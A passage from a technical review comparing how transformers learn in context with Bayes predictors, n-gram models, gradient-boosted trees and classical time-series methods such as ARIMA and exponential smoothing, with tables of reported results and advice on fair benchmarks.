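Zhou and colleagues wrote down weights for a transformer that avoids this problem. The first layer copies the previous symbols to each position. For each context length, the second layer finds how often each symbol follows the context and how often each precedes it, as proportions of the context's occurrences. An MLP can then recover the counts. For example, if 30% of the symbols in a 1,000-symbol sequence are A, and 10% of the As come right after a B, then B A has occurred 30 times. The remaining layers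 carry out the recursion, one context length at a time, so the transformer needs $D+2$ layers for contexts of up to $D$ symbols.

With $D=5$ that is seven layers, so the two-layer networks must do something simpler. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an MLP can approximate the right weights directly from the counts. To test this, they fixed the attention layers so that they collect the statistics used in their construction, and trained only the last MLP and the output layer. This hybrid performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer network, and removing the count information made it worse. The differences were small, though, and the test shows that the method would work, but not that the trained networks use it.

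The test trees came from the same prior as the training trees, so these results don't show how the networks would behave on a different kind of source.

### When contexts share hidden structure

Feder and Urbanke studied both questions: whether transformers can use structure that links different contexts, and what happens when that structure is wrong.

In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each of the 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair. The first part of the pair has two possible values, the second has eight, and each part follows its own Markov chain. A predictor that knows which symbol stands for which pair has to learn only 58 free probabilities, compared with 240 for an ordinary chain of 16 symbols. But this assignment of symbols to pairs (the encoding) changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it each time. Feder and Urbanke exactly computed the Bayes predictor, which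 averages over all 259,459,200 essentially different encodings.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 symbols, in bits (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor | – | 0.038 |
| Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs | – | 0.124 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 |
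| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a predictor that ignores the pairs, and four times as much training hardly helped. The eight-layer networks nearly matched the Bayes predictor. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from depth alone, because the deeper networks were also wider, and the eight-layer networks had a different training schedule.

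Regret at the end of the sequence also doesn't show how much a predictor lost earlier. The Bayes predictor loses 27.5 bits in total while finding the encoding, close to the 27.95 bits needed to pick out one of 259 million possibilities. Over the whole sequence, the eight-layer networks lost about 9 bits more than the Bayes predictor, and the two-layer networks about 100 bits more. After 256 symbols, the eight-layer networks' gap to Bayes was about 0.02 bits per symbol, ten times as large as after 1,024.

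The other sources have 64 symbols. In one, each symbol again stands for a pair, with eight values for each part, but the encoding never changes. In another, each sequence has its own popular symbols, which are more likely to come next whatever the current symbol is. A third, the control, has no such popular symbols. Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on an unlabelled mixture of these three.

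| Source | Largest gap, 2 layers | Largest gap, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, fixed encoding | 0.124 | 0.044–0.049 (4 layers) |
| Pairs, encoding changes | 0.13 | 0.022–0.025 (8 layers) |
| Popular symbols | 0.22 | 0.005–0.007 (8 layers) |
| No popular symbols | 0.087 | 0.037–0.041 (4 layers) |
| Mixture, first four symbols | 0.019–0.020 | 0.007–0.008 (4 layers) |

### Four tests of the Bayes predictor as a guide

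A network could match the Bayes predictor's average loss without behaving like it in other ways. Feder and Urbanke therefore calculated what the Bayes predictor would do in four further situations and compared this with what the trained networks did. Some of the tests use a setting called depth. At depth 0, with no popular symbols, every next symbol is equally likely, while at greater depths a few symbols have most of the probability.

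| Test | Quantity, in bits | Bayes prediction | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels | Regret after 1,024 symbols, depth 4 | 2.237 in the long run, 2.299 at this length | 2.309 |
| Changed source | Extra regret when both parts of the pair change, depth 4 | 0.345, twice the network's cost for one change | 0.350 |
| New symbol | Saving over a uniform guess, popular symbols, depth 1 | 0.799 | 0.793 |
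| New symbol | Saving over a uniform guess, no popular symbols | 0 | within 0.0005 of 0 |
| Copying | Gain from using the order of symbols, depth 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| Copying | The same, depth 3, after 64 symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

**Scrambled labels.** The network had trained on pairs with a fixed encoding. For the test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the 64 labels, so the two parts that the network had learned to recognise no longer followed separate chains. If $a$ and $b$ are the current parts and $a'$ and $b'$ the next ones, the Bayes predictor's regret tends in the long run towards

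$$R_\infty = H(a' \mid a) + H(b' \mid b) - H(a', b' \mid a, b),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. More data can't remove this regret, because two separate chains can't represent the dependence between the parts. The prediction of 2.237 bits is for an infinitely long sequence, so the fairer comparison is between the network's 2.309 and the Bayes predictor's 2.299 at the same length. A uniform guess would have a regret of about 2.89. On ordinary labels, the network's regret was 0.07.

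Here a classical method would eventually predict better. Bigram counts with additive smoothing assume nothing about pairs, so their regret would keep falling towards zero. But they would need a long sequence, because they would have 4,032 free probabilities to estimate.

**Changed source.** After 256 symbols, the transition probabilities changed for one or both parts of the pair. The network's regret was twice as large when both parts changed as when one did. Any predictor that treats the parts separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so it is evidence that the network keeps the parts separate, but not that it is Bayesian. The total regret is better evidence that it is Bayesian, because the network's 0.416 nearly matched the Bayes predictor's 0.417. Both still had this regret 768 symbols after the change because neither allowed for one.

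When the current symbol appears for the first time, an induction head has no earlier occurrence to match. If the sequence has popular symbols, though, the symbols so far still show which ones they are. The networks used this information when it was useful in their training family, and otherwise predicted almost uniformly. Predicting from the frequencies of all the symbols so far was sometimes much worse. At depth 8, after 64 symbols, that method's loss was 0.21 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's, while the transformer's was about 0.01 bits higher.

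**Copying.** To measure how much symbol order helps prediction, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of networks, one on ordinary sequences and one on shuffled copies. The network trained on shuffled copies could learn which symbols are common but not which symbols tend to follow which. At depth 0 with popular symbols, order carries no information, and the network trained on ordinary sequences did slightly worse. After 32 symbols, allowing for order worsened its predictions by about twice as much as it worsened the Bayes predictor's. At depths 2 and 3, using order helped, and it helped more at depth 3, as predicted.

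The match wasn't always this close. With scrambled labels at depth 4, the two-layer network's regret was 0.21 bits above the Bayes predictor's after 32 symbols, although the gap had nearly closed by 1,024. On the simplest source, a network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 also differed clearly from the Bayes predictor when the bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. A hundred tosses later, the network's regret was 0.17 bits lower. By then the numbers of heads and tails were almost equal, which practically never happens in training on these two coins, and the network's deviation from the Bayes predictor happened to improve its predictions. The Bayes predictor is a useful guide to how a network behaves outside its training family, but training doesn't guarantee that the two will match there.

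### Does attention count and the MLP estimate?

Feder and Urbanke explain these results with their proposal that attention collects the statistics $S(x)$ from the sequence $x$, and the MLPs learn the function $F$ that turns those statistics into the forecast $\hat p = F(S(x))$.

For an ordinary Markov chain, $S$ is the counts of the symbols that have followed the current symbol. With popular symbols, it must also include frequencies from the whole sequence. With a changing encoding, the network has to find out which symbols share a part, by comparing what follows each one, before it can combine their counts. This would explain why that source needed more layers. If this account is right, the gap to Bayes should also be largest in the middle of a sequence, when the data have narrowed down the possibilities but not to one, and it was for the changing encoding and several other sources.

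Feder and Urbanke warn that a match in loss can't confirm this, and evidence from other networks only partly supports it. Zhou and colleagues' attention-only networks did badly, which suggests that MLPs are needed when the forecast depends on counts in a complicated way. But D'Angelo and colleagues found smoothing in the attention layer, where the start token supplied the pseudo-counts. Gibson and colleagues traced Markov-chain circuits in which an MLP encoded pairs of symbols before the second attention layer averaged them. Real networks evidently don't always keep the two jobs separate. A direct test would be to change the statistics in the activations and check whether the forecast changes as $F$ implies.

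### Language models and n-gram models

A language model could predict text better than an n-gram model either by learning more from the training corpus or by adapting better to the current document. The experiments above are only about adaptation. The predictors in this section count symbols within one sequence, whereas an n-gram model of text gets most of its counts from a large training corpus.

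Sparse counts are a serious problem for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, so even a huge corpus will lack most longer contexts. Smoothing deals with this by falling back on shorter contexts, which throws away information. A basic n-gram model also treats "the dog chased the" and "the cat chased the" as unrelated contexts, although what follows one is good evidence about what follows the other.

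Feder and Urbanke's sources are small models of this kind of sharing. Ordinary language is probably closer to their fixed encoding than to their changing one. Dogs and cats are similar in nearly every document, so a language model can store that similarity in its weights, and even two-layer networks learned to use a fixed encoding fairly well. A changing encoding, where the model has to work out the structure afresh, is more like a program with unfamiliar variable names. Transformers aren't the only models that share information between contexts. Feder and Urbanke cite hierarchical Bayesian language models from 1995 and 2006 that did so with counts, so a fair comparison would have to include methods like these.

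The work on real language models that D'Angelo and colleagues cite doesn't settle the question. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) found that n-gram statistics can approximate some of a transformer's predictions, but this doesn't explain how the model chooses which statistics to use. *Infini-gram* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) scaled n-gram models to a trillion tokens with no limit on context length, and D'Angelo and colleagues take it as a sign that counting is still useful at that scale.

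Feder and Urbanke suggest how their four tests might apply to language models. A model should make sensible predictions after a word that is new to the document, and should copy earlier continuations only when there is enough evidence that this helps. On text unlike its training data, its wrong assumptions should keep making its predictions worse, however long the prompt is. It should also adapt slowly when the source changes. That last prediction seems doubtful for ordinary text, because documents often change topic or speaker, and training would teach a model to adapt quickly to such changes.

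Feder and Urbanke did not test these predictions on language models, and their largest network had 26 million parameters. Nobody can calculate regret or the gap to Bayes for text, because its true source is unknown. Researchers could still train a transformer and several n-gram models on the same corpus, then add one improvement to the n-gram models at a time: better smoothing, counts from the current document, and sharing statistics between similar words. The reduction in the transformer's lead at each step would show how much that improvement helps.

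## Tables and time series: comparison with tree ensembles and classical forecasting

In the controlled experiments above, researchers chose the task family, so they could calculate or approximate the best possible predictor. Nobody knows the task family behind hospital records or electricity demand, so we can't calculate regret or the gap to Bayes for them. But if learned priors explain the networks' accuracy, we can still predict that the networks will do best on small datasets, where prior knowledge matters most, and that their lead will shrink as data accumulate. They should also do badly on data whose structure was missing from their training tasks.

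### How TabPFN predicts a table

TabPFN, developed by Prior Labs, applies Müller and colleagues' amortised inference to tables. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026), its developers generate artificial training tables from a mixture of random processes. Some of these processes are neural networks with random weights. Others imitate cause and effect by making each column a random function of some other columns plus noise, with one column serving as the label. Later versions add missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers. TabPFN then learns to predict hidden labels, as Müller and colleagues' network did.

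To use TabPFN, someone supplies a whole labelled table and the new rows, and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights. The cost of comparing rows grows in proportion to

$$N_c\,(N_c + N_q),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of labelled rows and $N_q$ is the number of new ones. With 1,000 new rows, 10,000 labelled rows require 110 million comparisons and 100,000 require about 10 billion.

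The main classical alternative is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree predicts by checking a series of conditions, such as whether a patient is over 60. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular versions. They usually predict more accurately after tuning, which means choosing settings such as tree depth by testing them on held-out data.

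### Where trees still win

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) compares eight pretrained networks with tuned boosted trees on 171 classification datasets. The two researchers, both at ETH Zurich, had no part in developing the networks. One network, TabFM, predicted better than the boosted trees and the other seven networks, even after the researchers replaced half of its transformer blocks with a simple linear formula.

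*Beyond IID* (2026) gives a better idea of when trees win, though at least one author is affiliated with Prior Labs. The researchers selected 142 datasets, each with between 100 and a million training rows, from 1,128 candidates. They compared three untuned models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight other methods, including tuned trees and conventional neural networks.

The pretrained networks did best on small datasets and on those whose test rows were a random sample of the table. They remained competitive up to 100,000 rows when the test rows came from a later period than the training rows. Trees and conventional neural networks did better on larger datasets and on grouped data, where the test rows come from sources absent from training, such as a new hospital.

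The result for grouped data fits the explanation from priors if the networks' training tables contained few groups of related rows. The trees also had an advantage because the researchers could tune them by holding out whole groups, while the pretrained networks were not tuned this way.

The result for large datasets is less clear. Above 100,000 rows, the researchers didn't run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT and substituted the scores of an untuned random forest, so TabICLv2 was the only pretrained network they tested at that size. The benchmark also didn't include TabPFN-3, whose developers report in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that, on 13 datasets with up to a million rows, it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours.

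*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost on predicting which borrowers default and how much lenders then lose. CatBoost won on only one default dataset, which had 307,511 rows, and one loss dataset, which had 58,862 rows and was the largest for that task. This would fit a prior helping less as data grows, but the datasets also differed in other ways, so size may not be the reason.

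### A test with known functions

Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, both at default settings, on mathematical functions whose true values are known. A Gaussian process has an explicit prior, set by a kernel, which is a formula for how similar the outputs should be for nearby inputs. The table shows both methods' errors on two functions of ten inputs with little noise, where always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

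| Function | Examples | Gaussian process | TabPFN v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Rosenbrock | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 |

On the Griewank function, the Gaussian process's kernel was a very good prior, and the Gaussian process did much better with 100 examples than TabPFN did with 400. On the Rosenbrock function, TabPFN did better, and its lead grew with more data. An unsuitable kernel can slow learning so much that the classical method falls further behind the pretrained network as data accumulate.

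### A vote or a prototype

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines how three pretrained networks turn their internal representations into a class label. The study used 49 datasets to look for a simple rule that would reproduce each network's predictions.

The rule proposed for TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. It uses the attention weights between rows in layer 9 of the network's 12 layers, numbered from 0. If a new row attends to two rows labelled "yes" with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and to a row labelled "no" with a weight of 0.3, the vote gives "yes" a probability of 0.7.

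A nearest-prototype rule has been proposed for TabICLv2, a network that compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows. The rule averages the final vectors of the training rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the closest average.

The two rules can give different predictions. Suppose each row's vector is a single number, the "yes" rows are at 1, 2 and 9, and the "no" rows are at 5, 6 and 7. A new row at 8.8 is closest to the "yes" row at 9, so a vote that gives this neighbour most of the weight predicts "yes". But the average is 4 for the "yes" rows and 6 for the "no" rows, so the prototype rule predicts "no".

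Biloš and colleagues applied several rules to each network's internal vectors or attention weights. The table shows the share of correct predictions. Mitra, a third network, also processes each cell of its input table separately.

| Network | Its own output | Weighted vote | Five nearest neighbours | Nearest prototype | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
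| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

Of these rules, the vote clearly matches TabPFNv2 best. Its probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's, with 0.93 for two classes and 0.80 for ten. Forcing layer 9 to attend equally to every row cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the most common class.

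The prototype rule has weaker support. It is almost as accurate as TabICLv2, but so are nearest neighbours and a linear classifier, so we can't use accuracy to determine which rule the network resembles most. The result does show that the network's final vectors already separate the classes well. The prototype rule also failed for the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers.

Another experiment complicates the account of TabPFNv2. Cannistraci and Vogt replaced one layer at a time with a fitted linear formula that processes each row separately, so it can't take a vote among rows. Replacing the first layer did serious damage. Replacing any other layer lowered AUROC by no more than 0.043 on average over eight clinical datasets. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

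Other layers can apparently supply much of the information carried by the vote in layer 9, because replacing that layer did less damage than it should have if the vote were the only way for the answer to reach a new row. Forcing equal attention may have exaggerated layer 9's importance by feeding later layers an average that they never normally receive. Zero ablation can exaggerate importance in the same way. The two studies also used different datasets and measures, so running both interventions on the same tables would help show how much the model depends on layer 9.

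Biloš and colleagues say that their rules reproduce the networks' input-output behaviour and are "not claims about internal computation". The rules still help predict failures. For example, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should corrupt a vote, and it did in TabPFNv2.

### Which head, and which intermediate values?

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, tried to locate computations in the version of TabPFN-2.5 that predicts numbers. In each of its 18 layers, they studied the three attention heads that move information between columns. They used two artificial tasks, predicting $ab + c$ and predicting the square of the sum of 50 inputs.

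They ablated one head at a time and measured how many standard deviations the output changed. The table shows each head's largest effect, with layers counted from 1.

| Head | $ab + c$ | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.015 (layer 14) | 0.023 (layer 16) |
| Second | 0.016 (layer 13) | 0.035 (layer 18) |
| Third | 0.076 (layer 1) | 0.074 (layer 17) |

On both tasks, the third head of a layer had the largest effect, but the two layers were at opposite ends of the network (layer 1 and layer 17). Heads in different layers have separate weights, so these are different components even though they share a number. With only two tasks, we can't tell whether the important layer depends on the difficulty of the problem or on some other difference between the tasks.

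The effects are small and don't show what the heads compute. In the first layer, the first head's attention was about as concentrated as the third's, but removing the first head had almost no effect, so concentrated attention wasn't a reliable sign of a head's importance.

The researchers also patched clean activations into runs with altered inputs. Replacing the entire residual stream at any layer restored the clean prediction. This result is nearly guaranteed, because later layers have no other source of information, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the network spreads information widely. Patching single heads was less successful. On the second task, the largest effects of patching the second or third head were shifts away from the clean prediction.

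Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) had earlier used probes to look for intermediate values in TabPFN v2, in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*. For targets of the form $\alpha x + \beta y$, they first gave the network a separate dataset for each pair of coefficients. Probes trained on the combined activations couldn't recover the coefficients. They then put all the pairs into one dataset, with an extra column that identified the pair, and the probes succeeded from about layer 6. But the researchers acknowledge that a probe could do this by recognising the pair and recalling its coefficients.

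The probing results for the target $ab + c$ aren't good evidence that the network multiplies before it adds, although the researchers concluded that it does. A probe could read $ab$ in the middle layers, but a simpler explanation is that the activations there contain both $c$ and the answer $z$, which lets a linear probe get $ab$ by computing $z - c$. Probes could already read the answer at layer 5, and the product became readable at about the same depth. A better test would be to change the product inside the network and check whether the answer changes by the same amount.

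### Does the mechanism explain the accuracy?

These mechanisms mostly describe how the networks compute predictions, rather than why those predictions are accurate. TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra have accuracies within one percentage point of each other, although different rules describe them best, so a particular rule can't be what makes them accurate. Accuracy depends on the weights used in a vote or the vectors averaged by a prototype rule. The networks learned which rows to treat as similar by training on many tables.

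Most of the depth also seems unnecessary. When Cannistraci and Vogt replaced half the layers of each network with a linear formula, the median loss of AUROC was at most 0.002. When they kept only one layer and deleted the rest without substituting the formula, most networks did no better than guessing. So the deleted layers do change the vectors, but usually in a way that a linear formula can imitate. Some tasks need more depth. When the formula replaced all but one layer, the largest average loss for networks that process each row as a unit was 0.128, on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule.

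*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training data matter. The paper's own models trained on 6.4 billion rows, and it estimates that leading networks such as TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 trained on 40 to more than 100 billion. It attributes its models' lower accuracy in part to this difference and to the leading networks' more advanced priors. But the networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

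Researchers could test the explanation properly by training copies of one network on different collections of artificial tables. If priors are responsible, each copy should predict best on the real tables that most resemble its training collection.

### ARIMA and exponential smoothing

A forecast has to use the order of the data, whereas the order of rows in a table usually carries no information. ARIMA predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and forecast errors, often after replacing each value with its change from the previous one to remove a trend. In a simple case, if a series averages 100 and 70% of any deviation from that average carries over to the next step on average, the forecast after a value of 110 is 107.

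Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and moves it part of the way towards each new value. If the weight is 0.3 and the level is 100, a new value of 110 raises the level to 103. Fuller versions do the same for the trend and the seasonal pattern. Software can choose the form of either method automatically, but it still has to estimate the settings from each series.

A time-series foundation model instead learns from a large collection of series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes zero-shot forecasting, which is a form of in-context learning, as forecasting a new series from its history without re-estimating the model's parameters.

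### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. They generated 7,200 new series so that the model couldn't have seen them in training, with 200 series for each combination of nine random processes and four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 points). Each method forecast the next 12 points. The researchers fixed the main comparison in advance but added many of the later checks after seeing the results.

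TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations, and one of the classical methods had the lowest in the other 20. Automatic ARIMA accounted for 10 of those 20, the most of any classical method. Compared directly with ARIMA, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple series without seasons | TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA are about equal |
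| Seasonal ARIMA series, two yearly cycles | TimesFM-3 has 42% less error than ARIMA, but repeating last year's values is better still |
| Seasonal ARIMA series, four or more cycles | ARIMA has 21–24% less error than TimesFM-3 |
| Sudden jump in level during the history | TimesFM-3 is slightly better |
| Random demand with many zeros | TimesFM-3 is no better than simple summaries of past demand |

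TimesFM-3's main strength was avoiding very bad forecasts. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for the same kind of data, compared with 2.22 times for ARIMA and 3.50 times for exponential smoothing. Both classical methods did worst with only two yearly cycles of data, when the software almost never chose a seasonal model. Even on series generated by an exponential-smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of repeating last year's values.

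Knowing the right family of models is therefore not enough if the history is too short to estimate a model from it. To measure how much having to choose a model hurts ARIMA's forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues also gave ARIMA the correct form and let it estimate only the coefficients. This version beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations where the data came from an ARIMA process. These results are consistent with TimesFM-3 having learned a useful prior, but the researchers stress that their study can't show why it behaves as it does.

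TimesFM-3's advantage was limited to fairly short forecasts. In 48-point forecasts, ARIMA had the smaller worst-case error over the second half. For one process that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128.

Results on real data were also mixed. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries that ranked fifth to seventh. On 101 economic series observed after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented training data, ARIMA had an average error of 0.54 and TimesFM-3 had 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant.

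ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, and exponential smoothing took 0.11 seconds. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card or 0.047 seconds on an ordinary processor with 12 threads, but it needs about 1.3 gigabytes of memory and its licence forbids commercial use.

### How much data a classical method needs

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the break-even point, the smallest amount of training data at which a classical method forecasts at least as well as the best foundation model. On 30 public datasets, they compared versions of the foundation models Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama with ARIMA, exponential smoothing, repetition of the last season, and XGBoost. They trained the classical methods on 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the available data.

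| Result | Datasets | Training points at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model always ahead | 16 | – |
| Classical method catches up with 5% of the data or less | 6 | 21 to 6,324 |
| Classical method catches up with 20% or more | 8 | 24 to 22,177 |

Classical methods caught up early on smooth series that change slowly, such as exchange rates, where simple extrapolation works well. Foundation models tended to do better on short seasonal series, at least until there was enough history to fit a classical model. But neither the length of a series nor its other measured properties reliably predicted which group a dataset belonged to. A classifier trained on four such properties was right for 40% of the datasets, while always guessing the largest group would have been right for 53%.

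The 16 wins for foundation models probably overstate their advantage. Jerome and Simon compared the best of six foundation models with the best of four other methods, choosing both by their test results, so the foundation models had more chances to do well by luck. They also fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most 200 recent points and limited the seasonal period to 24 steps. On data recorded every 15 minutes, a daily cycle is 96 steps long, so neither method could represent it. They didn't tune XGBoost, and they acknowledge that stronger baselines might break even earlier.

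The whole experiment took about four hours on one graphics card for the foundation models, including attempts to fine-tune them, and about an hour on an ordinary processor for the other methods. Fine-tuning was rarely worth the effort. LoRA, a common lightweight method, improved accuracy by more than 5% on only three datasets and worsened it by more than 5% on 11.

### A theoretical limit on linear attention

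Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, studied autoregressive series, in which

$$x_{t+1} = \rho_1 x_t + \rho_2 x_{t-1} + \dots + \rho_p x_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The coefficients $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$ are fixed and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is random noise. (The first author is not the Zhou of the context-tree experiments.) They proved that, for any finite history, a single linear attention layer has a larger expected squared error than the best linear predictor, even with the best possible weights. For Gaussian noise, the difference typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the history.

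The case $p = 1$ shows why. The best forecast is $\rho_1 x_n$, but a linear attention layer has to multiply $x_n$ by averages of products of earlier values. We can choose the layer's weights so that the multiplier is about right on average, but the averages vary randomly from one series to the next, and this variation shrinks only as the history grows.

The theorem is weaker evidence against transformers than the paper's title suggests. It compares them with a linear predictor that already has the best coefficients for the series, so no method could beat it on these data. A fitted autoregression has to estimate these coefficients, which adds an error of roughly $p\sigma^2/n$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients, $n$ is the number of observations and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. So the theorem doesn't show that a transformer must predict worse than a fitted autoregression.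 It also covers only attention without softmax or MLPs.

The simulations fit this more limited reading. On simple autoregressive series with 24 points, ARIMA with the correct form had an error of 1.35, compared with 1.42 for TimesFM-3. When ARIMA's form had to be selected automatically, TimesFM-3 did at least as well.

### Copying an earlier stretch

A very simple method can beat a large model when the model uses its context badly. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested a method that finds the earlier stretch most similar to the last few values and copies what came next. For example, if the series is 1, 3, 7, 4, 1.1, 2.9, the last two values are closest to 1, 3, so the method forecasts 7, 4.

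Chaotic systems are difficult to forecast far ahead because small differences grow quickly. On 135 such systems, with 512 points of history, copying gave lower average errors than all six pretrained models tested, including Chronos, TimesFM-2.0 and Moirai-2.0. It also reproduced the long-term shape of the systems' behaviour better, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

Copying resembles what an induction head does, except that it matches a similar run of numbers instead of an identical token. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads could combine to do it, and they present Chronos forecasts that closely follow an earlier stretch of the series. These forecasts show only what the model outputs, so establishing the mechanism would require finding the heads and changing which stretch they attend to.

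Chronos did better on these systems than the other transformers, probably because of its training loss. Chronos divides the possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*). Many other models train on squared error or a similar loss, which favours predicting an average or middle value and so flattens the oscillations over a long forecast. Yu and colleagues also found that a related model, Chronos-Bolt, missed fast oscillations because it grouped 16 points into one token.

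Copying works poorly on a series with a steady trend, because it can never forecast a value outside the range of the history. Chaotic systems often return close to earlier states, so copying suits them unusually well. The experiment also predates TimesFM-3.

### Making a fair comparison

Much of the disagreement about pretrained models comes from how researchers compare them. A good comparison would work like this:

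1. **Tune the baselines.** Give each classical method a reasonable amount of tuning and include simple methods such as repeating the last season or copying an earlier stretch. *OmniTabBench* (2026) compares trees, neural networks and TabPFN with their default settings. That is useful to someone who won't tune anything, but it doesn't show which method can be most accurate.
2. **Choose models before testing.** Use validation data to pick the best model of each kind. Picking the winner from the test results favours whichever side has more entries.
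3. **Check for contamination.** Test data may have been part of a pretrained model's training data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an analysis by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training data. An overlap of just 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. Simulated series and data recorded after training avoid this problem.
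4. **Split the data as in real use.** To predict outcomes at new hospitals, hold out whole hospitals. To predict the future, test on later data.
5. **Vary the amount of data.** A single size can hide a change of winner, as with two and four seasonal cycles. Shortening the same dataset is better than comparing small datasets with large ones, which may differ in other ways.
6. **Measure uncertainty as well as error.** About 80% of outcomes should fall inside an 80% interval. For TimesFM-3, the average was between 80% and 83% at every history length in the main simulation, but individual combinations ranged from 58% to 92%. The more accurate method can also have the worse intervals. On one engineering problem with 40 examples, Johnson and colleagues' Gaussian process had less than half of TabPFN's error, but its intervals were much too narrow and scored worse.
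7. **Give the baseline the same prior knowledge.** In the simulations, this means telling ARIMA the correct form of the process. For tables, researchers could choose the trees' default settings using the artificial tables that trained TabPFN. If the network's lead then shrank, much of it must have come from knowledge that a classical method could also use.

Classical methods can also be given more information than the transformer. Ebrahim and colleagues gave the classical methods the length of the seasonal cycle but gave TimesFM-3 only the raw numbers. Adding the month as an input made TimesFM-3's forecasts worse in seven of eight seasonal combinations, so missing information doesn't fully explain its deficit there. When the classical methods had to detect the cycle from the data, ARIMA's worst-case ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. The ratio fell because the best available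 forecast got worse, not because ARIMA's worst forecasts improved. The method that repeats last year's values was no longer given the length of a year.
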